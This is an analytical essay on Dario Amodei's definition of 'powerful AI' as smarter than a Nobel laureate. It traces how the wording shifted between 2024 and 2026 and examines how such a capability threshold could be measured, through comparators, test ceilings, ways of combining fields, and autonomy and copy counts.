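# Defining "Powerful AI" as Smarter Than a Nobel Laureate

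## What "powerful AI" means and where the definition comes from

"Powerful AI" means an AI system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners at most intellectual work and can do that work on its own, quickly and in millions of copies. No such system existed when the term came into use. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defined the term by six properties in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and summed them up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic gave the United States government a shorter version of the definition in March 2025, and Amodei used the term again in two 2026 essays, one on the risks of AI and one on policy.

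"Powerful AI" is similar to an older term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many rival definitions but usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Both terms name a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that a system either has or has not reached. Small differences in wording can determine whether a system meets the definition, which matters because forecasters attach dates to these thresholds and companies plan around them.

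### The six properties

*Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Amodei wanted to describe five to ten years of very fast progress in medicine, economic development and other areas, so he needed to define the starting point. He assumes a definition based on what the system can do, and grants that there is room for disagreement about it. The system would probably be similar in form to today's large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce language), but he allows for a different architecture, a different kind of training, or several models working together.

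The first property is intelligence, which he describes as being "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. In a footnote, he defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems in many domains, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether this is one ability or a collection of separate ones, and leaves the dispute for another time. That is reasonable in an essay, but anyone who wants to measure the property has to address the dispute, because if the abilities are separate, a system may surpass the laureates in one and trail them in another.

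Amodei also says that such a system could, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, and write difficult codebases (the full source code of a large program) from scratch. Some of these would be much better evidence of ability than others, because mathematicians can check a proof and agree on whether it is correct, while readers will keep disagreeing about how good a novel is.

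The next item in the definition covers interfaces. The system has everything that a person working remotely has, including text, audio, video, a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It can use these to order materials, direct experiments, and give instructions to people or take instructions from them. Amodei ends the item by requiring a skill above that of "the most capable humans in the world". That is a higher bar than the comparison with a Nobel laureate, and it also applies to work that has no Nobel Prize, such as making videos.

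Autonomy means that a person can give the system a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it will work on its own as a smart employee would, asking questions when something is unclear. The system has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei adds that it could, in theory, design new equipment for itself.

The remaining properties concern quantity. The computers used to train the model can run millions of copies of it. Each copy can take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except when it has to wait for the physical world or slower software. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or cooperate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs.

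Amodei describes a model with all of these properties, so on a strict reading a system that lacks one of them does not qualify. Oddly, if a developer trained an equally able model on a small cluster of computers, it would not count as powerful AI, because the cluster could not run millions of copies.

The oddity does not weaken the essay's argument, which uses the definition as a premise. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. Borrowing from economics, he argues that a world with abundant intelligence will be limited by something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. The limits he proposes are the slow pace of experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. The exact threshold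 hardly matters for this argument, because a system slightly below a laureate's level would have to wait for the same cell culture to grow as one slightly above it.

The properties other than intelligence also matter. In the section on biology, Amodei insists that he means a virtual biologist who runs experiments and invents methods, not a tool for analysing data. A virtual biologist needs the interfaces, autonomy and access to a laboratory, so a very clever program that only answered questions would not qualify. His claim that the rate of major discoveries could rise tenfold or more also depends on having many more talented researchers, which the copies of the AI would provide.

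### Why Amodei avoids "AGI"

Amodei calls AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" and prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". His objection is partly about tone. Earlier in the essay, he criticizes company leaders who talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take the subject less seriously.

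Amodei has a fair case on precision, since a list of six properties is more specific than a phrase like "human-level". But his two replacement terms do not quite match. An expert in science or engineering is much less exceptional than a Nobel laureate, and writing good novels belongs to neither field. Amodei uses both terms for the same thing, which suggests that he did not intend the laureate as a precise threshold. He gives no reason for choosing Nobel winners in the definition or its footnotes.

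It is doubtful that the new name escapes the hype. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry, argues that companies such as OpenAI revived interest in AGI in the 2010s and later made the term central to their marketing. It cites Amodei's "geniuses" as an example of AI firms' imagery. The criticism is strong against the slogan but weaker against the list of properties, because anyone can ask whether a given system has a property on the list. However, later documents preserved the slogan better than the list.

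### How the wording changed

Anthropic (2025) restated the definition on 6 March 2025 in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for proposals for a national AI plan. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on risk, reprinted the 2024 list and added a thought experiment with a much stronger description. In June, Amodei (2026) assumed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that readers already knew the term.

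| Text | Comparison with people | Other properties | Effect, against October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields | Interfaces, autonomy, physical tools, copies and speed, cooperation | Starting point |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "matching or exceeding" Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Interfaces, autonomy, physical tools | Mostly weaker: a tie is enough, and one copy will do |
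| Amodei, January 2026, definition | As in 2024 | As in 2024 | None |
| Amodei, January 2026, thought experiment | 50 million people, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner" | Large advantage in speed | Much stronger |
| Amodei, June 2026 | None stated; a link to the 2024 essay | None stated | None on paper, looser in use |

The version for the White House is the easiest to satisfy. With "matching or exceeding", Anthropic includes systems that only equal the laureates. Anthropic also removed writing from the named fields, along with the novels, which were the most subjective example. It dropped the requirement that a system be more skilled than the world's most capable people. A system now has to be able to use the interfaces, but Anthropic does not say how well. One change could make the definition stricter, because "most relevant fields" became "most disciplines", which could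 literally include history and law. Anthropic seems unlikely to have intended this, since all four of its examples are scientific or technical.

The larger change is that the list no longer includes the copies, the speed or the cooperation, while the "country of geniuses" remains as a "useful conceptual framework". Without the copies the image loses its basis, because a single system that equals a laureate is only one genius and a country needs millions. But the shorter list removes the oddity about small clusters, since a model can now qualify whatever the size of the cluster it runs on. Anthropic repeated the four properties word for word in its web post about the submission, but was firmer about timing, writing "will emerge" instead of "could emerge".

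*The Adolescence of Technology* raised the threshold again. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the 38-page essay as a sequel to Amodei's 2024 essay, and Amodei says that a discussion of risk should begin as his discussion of benefits did, with precision about the level of AI in question. He copies the six properties without their footnotes. Then he asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere in the world. All of them are "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", and the country can take ten mental steps for every one of ours.

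That description is stronger than the definition. "Smarter" has become "much more capable", which covers more than intelligence, and "a" Nobel Prize winner has become "any". It also adds statesmen. The fields listed in 2024 don't include politics, and persuading, negotiating and leading take different skills from biology. Someone could reasonably believe that a system is smarter than a typical laureate in most sciences and still doubt that it would outmanoeuvre every statesman alive.

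Amodei presents the passage as an analogy, not a new definition, and admits that it is imperfect because the inhabitants might have any motives, from complete obedience to something quite alien. But he relies on its stronger description to conclude that a competent official would probably report the most serious threat to national security in a century or more. Evidence that a system meets the 2024 definition would not be enough to establish that conclusion. Amodei uses another standard in the same essay when he argues that such AI may come soon. There he describes AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything", without the definition's qualifier "most".

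Fortune (2026) loosened the wording further, reporting that Amodei asked readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. In this version, the AI matches laureates instead of surpassing them, and the comparison is about knowledge instead of capability.

By June 2026, Amodei was citing the definition by linking to his 2024 essay. He writes in the newer essay that if the scaling laws (the observed tendency of AI systems to improve predictably as developers add computing power) hold for another year or two, the likely result is what he has called powerful AI. The formal definition is unchanged, but when he discusses the economy, he reasons from AI that does "most cognitive tasks far better than humans". This standard compares AI with humans in general, who are easier to beat than laureates, but it covers a broader range of tasks and requires a larger margin.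 It is probably more useful for an argument about jobs, because most jobs are not done by people at the level of a Nobel laureate.

### Setting a scene and returning a verdict

Amodei could vary his wording in this way without damaging his essays because they use the definition to help readers imagine roughly the same thing before the argument starts, and borderline cases do not matter for that purpose. A definition can also be used to decide whether a particular system qualifies. Two people who disagree about AI in general must then be able to examine the system and reach the same answer.

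Operationalising means replacing a verbal definition with a procedure that different judges could follow to the same verdict. For example, a law can forbid driving while drunk, which is easy to understand but leaves room for dispute about who counts as drunk. It can instead forbid driving above a fixed blood alcohol concentration, which a laboratory can measure. The fixed limit produces agreement, but alcohol concentration is only a proxy for danger, and some drivers above the limit are steadier than others below it.

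The usual instrument in AI is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It has a similar drawback, because a high score shows that a system can do those tasks but not how far the ability extends. A benchmark also needs a comparator, the person or group to compare the system with. Amodei's list contains several: the laureate for intelligence, the most capable humans in the world for work at a computer, and a smart employee for long tasks. To judge a system by the list, someone would have to specify each comparator, decide how many fields count as "most", and choose tasks to represent intelligence. Amodei did none of this, and didn't need to for an essay about the decade after powerful AI.

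Amodei does not use the Nobel laureate comparison in the legally binding rules he proposes. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a qualified third party to test every model above a set threshold of computing power. These mandatory tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Computing power is a crude guide to ability, but a regulator can measure it without first defining genius. Because the tests concern particular harms, a system could fail them while still well short of a laureate's ability in most fields.

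The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, states that the company's public benefit purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of "advanced AI". The phrase sets no level of capability, so the company can pursue that purpose without anyone deciding whether a threshold has been crossed.

The definition is harder to use in a forecast, because a forecast needs to be checked and the definition was written to set the scene in an essay. Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. To check that claim against a real system, a judge would first have to know which laureates the system must equal, and in which fields.

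## Which laureate, and in how many fields

The phrase "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" does not specify which laureate the system has to beat, or at what. A system could easily meet the standard under one interpretation and fall far short under another.

### Three readings of the comparison

One reading, which could be called the home-field reading, compares the system with laureates at the kind of work that won them their prizes. The system has to be better at biology than a typical laureate in biology, better at writing than a typical laureate in literature, and so on, for more than half of the fields that count.

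The visitor reading compares the system with the same laureate in every field. This is much easier to satisfy, because a scientist wins a Nobel Prize for work in one area. CityNews' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026) includes the physicist Francis Halzen, who had the idea of using the Antarctic ice to detect neutrinos (tiny particles that are very hard to observe). The prize is strong evidence of his ability in physics, but no evidence of how well he writes novels or code. Physics is not among the five fields Amodei names, so a system could know far less physics than Halzen and still be "smarter" than him in most of those fields.

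The world-best reading is the hardest to meet. It requires the system to be better than the best living person in each field, whether or not that person has won a prize.

Let A(f) be the system's ability in field f, and L(f) the ability of a typical living laureate who won for work in f. Let V(f) be the ability in f of one particular laureate, who may have won for work in another field, and B(f) the ability of the best living person in f.

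| Reading | What the system must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Visitor | A(f) > V(f) in more than half of the fields |
| Home field | A(f) > L(f) in more than half of the fields |
| World best | A(f) > B(f) in every field |

B(f) cannot be lower than L(f) or V(f), because a living laureate is one of the living people. A system that beats the best living person in every field therefore beats every living laureate too. The reverse does not hold, because a system can be better at mathematics than a chemistry laureate and still be far worse than the best living mathematician.

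Amodei writes of "a" Nobel Prize winner and then of many fields, which suggests comparing the system with a single laureate, even in fields outside that laureate's own. But he goes on to say that this property means the system can prove unsolved theorems, and being better at mathematics than a prize-winning chemist does not imply that. The inference only makes sense if the comparison is with people who are outstanding at mathematics. A comparison with outstanding people in each field is therefore probably closer to what he had in mind.

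Amodei's second property complicates this by setting a higher bar, "the most capable humans in the world", for everything that a person can do through a computer. Mathematicians, programmers and novelists can do almost all of their important work that way. For biology and engineering, his examples include ordering materials and directing experiments, which cover most of the thinking and leave out only the manual work. So if the system does all of these tasks better than the most capable people, it does each field's work better than the best person in that field. This gives the world-best reading, in which A(f) > B(f) for every f.

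The requirement stays above the level of a typical laureate even if "the most capable humans" means a top group rather than the single best person, and even if some of a field's skill is manual. Amodei also writes "again" before stating the higher standard, as though the first property had already set it.

A system needs all six properties, and any system that has the second also has the first, so the comparison with laureates is strictly speaking redundant. It only decides cases under a version without the higher standard, such as the one Anthropic sent to the White House. Still, most people who use the term remember the laureate, so it matters how good a yardstick laureates would be.

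### What a Nobel Prize rewards

Nobel committees honour discoveries. In the official list *All Nobel Prizes in Physiology or Medicine*, the 2009 citation is for discovering how telomeres and the enzyme telomerase protect chromosomes, and the 2008 citations are for identifying the viruses that cause cervical cancer and AIDS. The citations do not mention the winners' general intelligence. We can infer that the winners were very able, but only from the one piece of work each citation describes.

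That work may also be old. Times Higher Education's *Do great minds think alike?* (2017), which surveyed 50 laureates, reports that a few people win in their thirties but most receive the prize late in life, for research that took decades. Someone who made a discovery at 30 and received the prize at 75 was probably a different sort of thinker at the two ages, and "a Nobel Prize winner" could refer to either. *Longest Lived Nobel PRIZE Laureates* (2026), a page on a personal website, lists two living laureates over 100, Torsten Wiesel and Leo Esaki. Amodei probably did not mean to compare AI with laureates as they are today, whatever their age, but "typical living laureate" literally includes them.

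A prize won early in a career also doesn't show that all of the laureate's later judgement is sound. Brian Josephson won the physics prize in 1973, at 33, and Times Higher Education notes that his later research on parapsychology attracted criticism. Josephson calls himself a heretic and thinks universities should be more open to people like him. Whoever is right about parapsychology, he won the prize for his work as a young physicist.

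About three quarters of the laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine by 2019 also shared their prize. Figures from the American Association for the Advancement of Science total 334 prizes in these fields, of which 149 went to one person and 185 to two or three. This understates how much scientists depend on colleagues, because a prize can have at most three winners and many discoveries come from large teams. If ten people made a discovery together, the ability behind it belonged to the group, and it is hard to say how much of that ability to credit to one laureate in a comparison with a machine.

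Winning also depends on circumstances. In the 2017 survey, 16 percent of the laureates thought their prize-winning research would probably have been impossible under 2017 funding conditions, and another 47 percent said only that they could "possibly" have done it. One laureate had won for a sideline and another for work done as a student. With the same abilities, these laureates might not have won if they had started their careers later or in a stricter laboratory.

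Another difficulty is that much of a laureate's achievement can lie in choosing the question. Richard Roberts, who shared the 1993 medicine prize for work on gene splicing, told Times Higher Education that he had asked a simple question to which other scientists wrongly thought they knew the answer. In 2017, a colleague in California said that artificial intelligence had shown little ability "to ask new questions". The remark is no guide to current systems, but an examination does leave out this ability, because its writer has already chosen the questions. A system could answer all of them better than Roberts and still not have thought of the question he asked.

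Finally, laureates are a poor sample of the best scientists. Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* describes an analysis by John Ioannidis and colleagues, who divided research into 114 fields and found that a minority accounted for the prize-winning work. Ophthalmology, emergency medicine and environmental engineering had no prizes. Nearly all the prize-related papers had fewer citations than many other papers of the same period. Ioannidis and his colleagues concede that citations are an incomplete measure of impact, and that a few of their fields, such as law, were very unlikely to produce a science prize. But an outstanding eye researcher is presumably as good a scientist as an outstanding geneticist, and readers could not learn that from the list of laureates.

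### Fields without a Nobel Prize

The home-field reading also fails in three of Amodei's five named fields, because L(f) does not exist for mathematics, programming or engineering. *All Nobel Prizes*, the official record, has six categories: physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature, peace and economic sciences. Of Amodei's other two fields, writing roughly matches literature, while biology is split between physiology or medicine and chemistry. Frederick Sanger, for example, won both of his chemistry prizes for methods that are now basic to biology.

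The obvious fix is to use the highest award in each of those fields. Mathematics has two candidates. The International Mathematical Union gives the Fields Medal every four years to between two and four mathematicians, who must be under 40 at the start of the year. The Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters gives the Abel Prize every year, with no age limit and usually for a lifetime of work. The choice would change the comparison considerably, because a Fields medallist is likely to be near the height of their powers, while the Abel Prize tends to come late in a career, more like the Nobel. Andrew Wiles was just past 40 when he completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he was too old for the Fields Medal and received the Abel Prize two decades later.

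Computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize is the Turing Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives each year for contributions of lasting importance. Many winners are theorists or designers of systems and languages. Their work has often changed how other people program, but they aren't necessarily the fastest or most reliable at writing a large codebase, which is Amodei's example of what the system should be able to do. A very good professional programmer might do that better than several of them, so a Turing Award winner could be too low a standard for that task.

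Engineering has several large international prizes, but none has the standing of a Nobel, and some engineering achievements win Nobel Prizes in other fields. John Goodenough, for example, shared the 2019 chemistry prize for his part in developing lithium-ion batteries.

"Nobel Prize winner" works in conversation as shorthand for a person at the very top of a field, and readers know roughly what it means even in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize. But anyone judging whether an AI meets the definition would have to replace the shorthand with specific awards or people, and each replacement would move the threshold a little.

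### Laureates and intelligence tests

Tests have a poor record of picking out future laureates. This weakens the case for replacing the prize with a test, even if the aim is to compare what Amodei calls "pure intelligence".

The best-known case comes from a study of gifted Californian children that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in the 1920s. He chose most of them by their scores on an intelligence test. Among the children he screened and rejected were William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor, and Luis Alvarez, who worked on particle physics. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think*, Alvarez was about ten when he took the test and had a doctorate from the University of Chicago by 25. Since the early 1990s, critics have cited the two rejections as evidence that Terman's method or intelligence testing itself is flawed.

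Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, tested that criticism by simulating Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates. They accounted for the unreliability of the test scores and assumed a relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel Prize. In the simulation, Terman was unlikely to find a future laureate, mainly because future laureates are so rare and he set his minimum score so high. The changes he would have needed to identify either Shockley or Alvarez were impractical.

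Rough arithmetic makes their result less surprising. Terman's study had 1,528 subjects, about 0.9 percent of 168,000. Suppose the test was an impressively good predictor, and a future laureate was 20 times as likely as an average candidate to get in. Each of the two would then have had about an 18 percent chance, and the study would still have missed both about two times out of three.

The story of Shockley and Alvarez shows that being a laureate and having a very high test score are different things, but it does not show that intelligence is unimportant for science. Warne and colleagues conclude that predicting eminence requires measuring several mental abilities as well as traits other than mental ability. Outscoring every laureate would therefore not be enough to show that a system could do what the laureates did.

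The same study also found, according to Nautilus, that intelligence did not distinguish the subjects who went on to great success from those who did not, which looks worse for the tests. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), psychologists who study gifted young people, argue that differences within the top 1 percent do matter, and that weak research designs create the illusion of a level above which extra intelligence makes no difference. If there were such a level, "smarter than a laureate" would be a strange thing to want. They say a study can detect these differences if it has tests hard enough to separate people in the top 1 percent, a large sample, rare or demanding measures of success, and enough years for the subjects to become experts. A comparison within a group of about 1,500 people, all of whom had passed a high cut-off, is therefore unlikely to reveal much about Nobel Prizes.

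Terman eventually claimed less for his own tests, writing in 1954 that they do not predict "what direction the achievement will take", because interests and special aptitudes play a large part in making a scientist, a mathematician or a poet (quoted in Lubinski, 2016). This is a problem for any attempt to infer results in five fields from one measure of general ability.

### How rare a laureate is

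Lubinski and Benbow's demand for sufficiently hard tests is difficult to meet for the top 1 percent and hopeless for laureates. Every test has a ceiling, a level above which it can't tell people apart because they all answer nearly everything correctly. The ceiling depends partly on the questions and partly on the people used to norm the test. Publishers norm a test by giving it to a sample of people and recording how rare each score is, so they can't record the rarity of a score that no one in the sample reached.

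Times Higher Education counted about 235 living laureates in science, medicine and economics in 2017. A more recent figure is available for all six categories together. The official record gives 990 individual winners up to 2025, and the ten people who won in October 2026 bring the total to 1,000. *Longest Lived Nobel PRIZE Laureates* counts 688 of them as dead, which leaves 312. With a world population of about 8.3 billion:

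- 8.3 billion ÷ 235 ≈ 35 million, so about one person in 35 million is a living laureate in science, medicine or economics
- 8.3 billion ÷ 312 ≈ 27 million, so about one person in 27 million is a living laureate of any kind

Publishers usually norm adult intelligence tests on a few thousand people. A random sample of 3,000 would contain, on average, fewer than 0.0001 science laureates. A publisher would have to test 35 million people to expect one laureate, and more than 40 percent of humanity to expect a hundred, enough to say something useful about how laureates differ from one another.

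This calculation treats laureates as the 235 ablest people in the world, which they are not. For every laureate, there are surely many scientists who are just as able but worked on the wrong problem or in a field where no one wins the prize. Even if there were a hundred such people for each laureate, their level of ability would occur in only about one person in 350,000, and the sample of 3,000 would still most likely contain none of them.

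Psychologists who study gifted children avoid low test ceilings by giving 12-year-olds a university entrance examination written for 17-year-olds. Nothing similar exists for laureates, because there is no older group for whom someone has already written a harder test. A judge could test laureates directly rather than the general population. This may be feasible, since the 2017 survey reached 50 of them, about a fifth of those living. However, they would come from half a dozen disciplines, and the economists could not begin to answer a question hard enough to challenge the chemists. For each laureate, the test would measure the home-field reading in one subject and the visitor reading in the others.

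As a result, we lack evidence about AI just where the threshold lies. If a system reached the top of every test with reliable human scores, we would know only that its ability was somewhere above the tests' ceiling, and it could still be well below a laureate's or well above.

### Which fields, and how many

Even if someone solved all of these problems and could score a system in each field on a scale where 1 is the level of a laureate, they would still have to decide how to combine the scores. An imaginary system might score 1.6 in mathematics, 1.3 in programming, 0.6 in biology, 0.8 in engineering and 0.9 in writing.

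| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scores | 5.2 ÷ 5 = 1.04 | Passes |
| Above 1 in most fields | 2 of 5 | Fails |
| Above 1 in every field | Lowest score is 0.6 | Fails |
| Average, with biology counted twice | 5.8 ÷ 6 = 0.97 | Fails |
| Geometric average (fifth root of the product) | 0.98 | Fails |
| Above 1 in most fields, with mathematics split into algebra, analysis and geometry, each at 1.6 | 4 of 7 | Passes |

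In the average, the system's strength in mathematics makes up for its weakness in biology. That might be appropriate if the abilities were interchangeable, but a research institute can't cure a disease by proving more theorems. Averaging also requires 1.6 to be as far above a laureate as 0.4 is below, and mathematical ability has no natural unit that could make that true. The geometric average, which compares scores by ratio instead of by difference, is no less reasonable and gives the opposite result.

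Counting fields avoids this problem, because the judge only has to decide whether the system is above or below the laureate in each one. Amodei's word "most" suggests this rule. But the result depends on how the fields are divided. In the last row, splitting mathematics into three turns a failure into a pass without any change in the system. The word "relevant" is equally flexible, because Amodei ends his list with "etc." and does not say what the fields should be relevant to. If they should be relevant to the predictions in his 2024 essay, biology matters more than anything else on the list. A system that surpassed laureates in mathematics, programming and writing would satisfy "most" but might still be unable to bring about the medical progress for which he introduced the definition.

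Requiring a system to meet the standard in every field would remove this worry, but it is stricter than the text. It is also harsh, because a system that is weak in one field would fail no matter how many others it is strong in.

The rules disagree because the scores are uneven. If the system scored 1.2 everywhere, it would pass on every row. Researchers use the term "jagged profile" for performance that is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the older habit of placing machines and people on one line from less to more intelligent. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, describes narrow AI as performing at human level or better on a specific function, yet on such a line it appears below us because it can do so few things. A single position on the line cannot show both how good a system is and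 how widely its ability extends.

People have jagged profiles too, which is why the visitor reading is so easy, but a person's abilities tend to go together. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman argued that one general factor lies behind performance on different tests. Louis Thurstone later argued for several separate abilities. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes a way to reconcile these views, in which specific abilities sit beneath a general one, so someone strong in one area is likely to be strong in others. This makes it reasonable to assume that a Nobel-winning biologist could learn to program competently. The same correlations may not hold in a machine trained very differently, so each field needs its own test.

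The same work describes Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid ability, which people use on new problems that call for little prior knowledge, and crystallised ability, which rests on what they have learned. "Pure intelligence" sounds like the fluid kind. A system trained on enormous amounts of text could know much more than any laureate but be less skilled at solving truly new problems. A test that mixed the two abilities would hide this unevenness.

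### Does the verdict depend on the choice of tasks?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) generalizes this kind of difficulty. His subject is AGI, not powerful AI, but his argument applies to any claim that a system is capable across many fields. He first objects to "human-level" as a standard because people vary in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. Using Nobel laureates as the standard narrows the group of people but still doesn't specify the tasks.

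In his framework, a claim that a system is AGI must specify a family of possible tasks, a task distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of measuring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. For example, one of his nine conditions, which he calls breadth, requires the system to reach a set level of performance with a probability of at least 1 − δ when a judge draws tasks at random from the distribution. Here δ is the share of failures that the judge will tolerate.

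Majumdar then proves that the verdict can change when only the distribution changes. The proof uses a system that scores above the pass mark on one task and below it on another. The system passes if the distribution contains only the first task and fails if it contains only the second.

This is correct but not very worrying by itself, since nobody proposes to judge a system on a single task. It matters more if the verdict also changes between distributions that sensible people might choose, as it does for the imaginary system above. Its average is 1.04 with equal weights, and if a judge moves a share η of the total weight to biology, the average becomes 1.04 − 0.44η, which is below 1 once η is more than about 9 percent. Two reasonable judges could easily differ by that much over the importance of biology. But a system that scored 1.2 in every field would pass under any choice of weights.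 How much the distribution matters depends on how much a system's scores vary between fields and how close its average is to 1.

Majumdar also makes the stronger claim that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can overturn the verdict, but his proof does not support this. It adds a share η of a task that the system fails, which is certain to break breadth only if η is greater than δ, the share of failures the judge tolerates. If the judge tolerates failure on 5 percent of tasks and the system currently fails none, more than 5 percent of the examination has to be replaced before the system fails it. A system closer to the limit can fail after a smaller change. If it already fails on 4 percent of tasks, replacing just over 1 percent is enough. But every pass mark has borderline cases, and people don't usually conclude from them that passing a driving test is meaningless.

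Another of his theorems supports the other side. For a finite list of tasks, he shows that a system's lowest average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its weakest task, because the average is lowest when all the weight is on that task. A system that is above laureate level on every task is therefore above it under every distribution. This means the rule "above 1 in every field" can be applied without a distribution, as long as the judge has one agreed score for each field.

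Majumdar acknowledges that such a worst-case standard is well defined, but rejects it for a practical reason. If the range of tasks is wide enough, no system will pass, and an opponent can always add another impossible task. That is a fair objection to a standard covering all conceivable problems, but a weaker one to a definition with five named fields. A worst-case standard for those fields needs no weights, though someone must still choose which fields to include and which tasks determine the score within each.

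He also argues from Rice's theorem that no computer program can reliably decide whether a system is AGI. According to this result in computer science, no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a judge with a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each can still run the system and check the results.

Majumdar concludes from this that predictions of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks. That goes too far, because a prediction with a vague threshold still has content if the plausible versions of the threshold would all be met at about the same time.

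### When a loose comparator is enough

This suggests the best defence of Amodei's wording, which is that AI may pass both the typical laureate and the best person alive so quickly that the difference between them won't matter.

The philosophical part of the defence is sound. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument that we can recognise clear cases of general intelligence "without needing exact boundaries". People have it, and a pocket calculator does not, however good it is at arithmetic. Another part of the argument is that we judge other people by their behaviour and their solutions to problems, with no single decisive test, and should not demand more from machines. Laureates did not have to pass an examination either. By the same reasoning, a system that made important discoveries month after month in all five fields would be powerful AI, and there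 would be no point in arguing over the Abel Prize.

The empirical part depends on how fast ability grows. Suppose the best living mathematician is at 1.5 on a scale where a laureate is at 1. If a system's ability doubles every year, it will close that gap in about seven months, and the choice of comparator hardly affects a forecast. If its ability grows by 5 percent a year, closing the gap takes more than eight years, and the choice matters a lot. Amodei can cite the scaling laws in support of fast growth, but he claims predictable improvement only for cognitive skills "we are able to measure". That qualification matters because the disputed range lies above the ceiling of the tests, where we can measure least. Steady progress up to the ceiling is some evidence of progress beyond it, but doesn't establish the rate.

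The defence also works better for the height of the threshold than for the number of fields. Fast progress makes the different rules for combining fields give similar dates only if the slowest field also improves quickly, and there is reason to doubt that it will. A developer can check a program or a formal proof (one that a computer can verify step by step) almost at once and train the next system on the result, while a biological experiment may take months. Suppose the imaginary system's writing and engineering abilities doubled every year while its biology ability grew by 5 percent a year. It would be above laureate level in most fields within about two months, but in every field only after more than ten years.

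## Autonomy, speed and number of copies

A system that knew more biology than any laureate could still fail to cure a disease, because a cure takes months of experiments that someone has to plan, pay for and supervise. Amodei's other five properties let the system turn answers into finished work. Some of them concern what the model has learned to do, while others concern the computers it runs on and the equipment people let it use.

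### Model, hardware and access

| Property | What the model contributes | What its surroundings contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Nearly everything | Computing time for each problem |
| Interfaces | Skill with text, images, sound and a screen | Internet connection, accounts, permission to spend money |
| Autonomy | Keeping to a plan, noticing mistakes, knowing when to ask | Software that stores notes and keeps the model running for days |
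| Physical tools | Ability to direct equipment | Robots and laboratories on a network |
| Copies and speed | Its size, since larger models run more slowly | Number and speed of chips |
| Cooperation | Skill in dividing and combining work | Channels for messages between copies |

A developer can change everything in the right-hand column without training a new model. On a strict reading, a qualifying model would stop being powerful AI if its developer disconnected it from the internet, and would qualify again once reconnected.

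A system with the first property alone would therefore not count, but how far it fell short would depend on what was missing. A company that already had the chips could quickly supply accounts and connections, but if the system could not carry out a long project, the company would have to train it further, and that might not work. A system probably could not have the first property without some autonomy. One of Amodei's examples of intelligence is writing a difficult codebase from scratch, which can take people months, and a system that lost track of its plan after an hour could not do it.

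### How large is the country?

The figures below are a rough estimate of how many people working 40 hours a week the "country of geniuses" would replace. They assume one million copies, the low end of Amodei's "millions". They are an illustration, not his derivation of the 50 million in his 2026 essay.

| Hours each copy works per week | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
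| 40 | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| 168 (all of them) | 42 million people | 420 million people |

The lower left figure is 1,000,000 × 10 × 168 ÷ 40. At 10 times human speed, about 1.2 million copies working without a break would match 50 million people. But Amodei introduces the 50 million with "say", so he may have just wanted a number the size of a large country's population. Fortune's headline, in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, turns this hypothetical into a prediction that every AI cluster will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

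The speed is less certain than the headcount. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei says in a single sentence that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans" and that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. The definition he reprints a few paragraphs earlier gives a range of 10 to 100 times human speed. Fifty million geniuses would do the work of 500 million if each worked at ten times our pace, and of 10 billion, more than the world's population, at 200 times. Perhaps the hundreds refer to raw speed and the ten to what remains after delays, but he does not explain why the figures differ.

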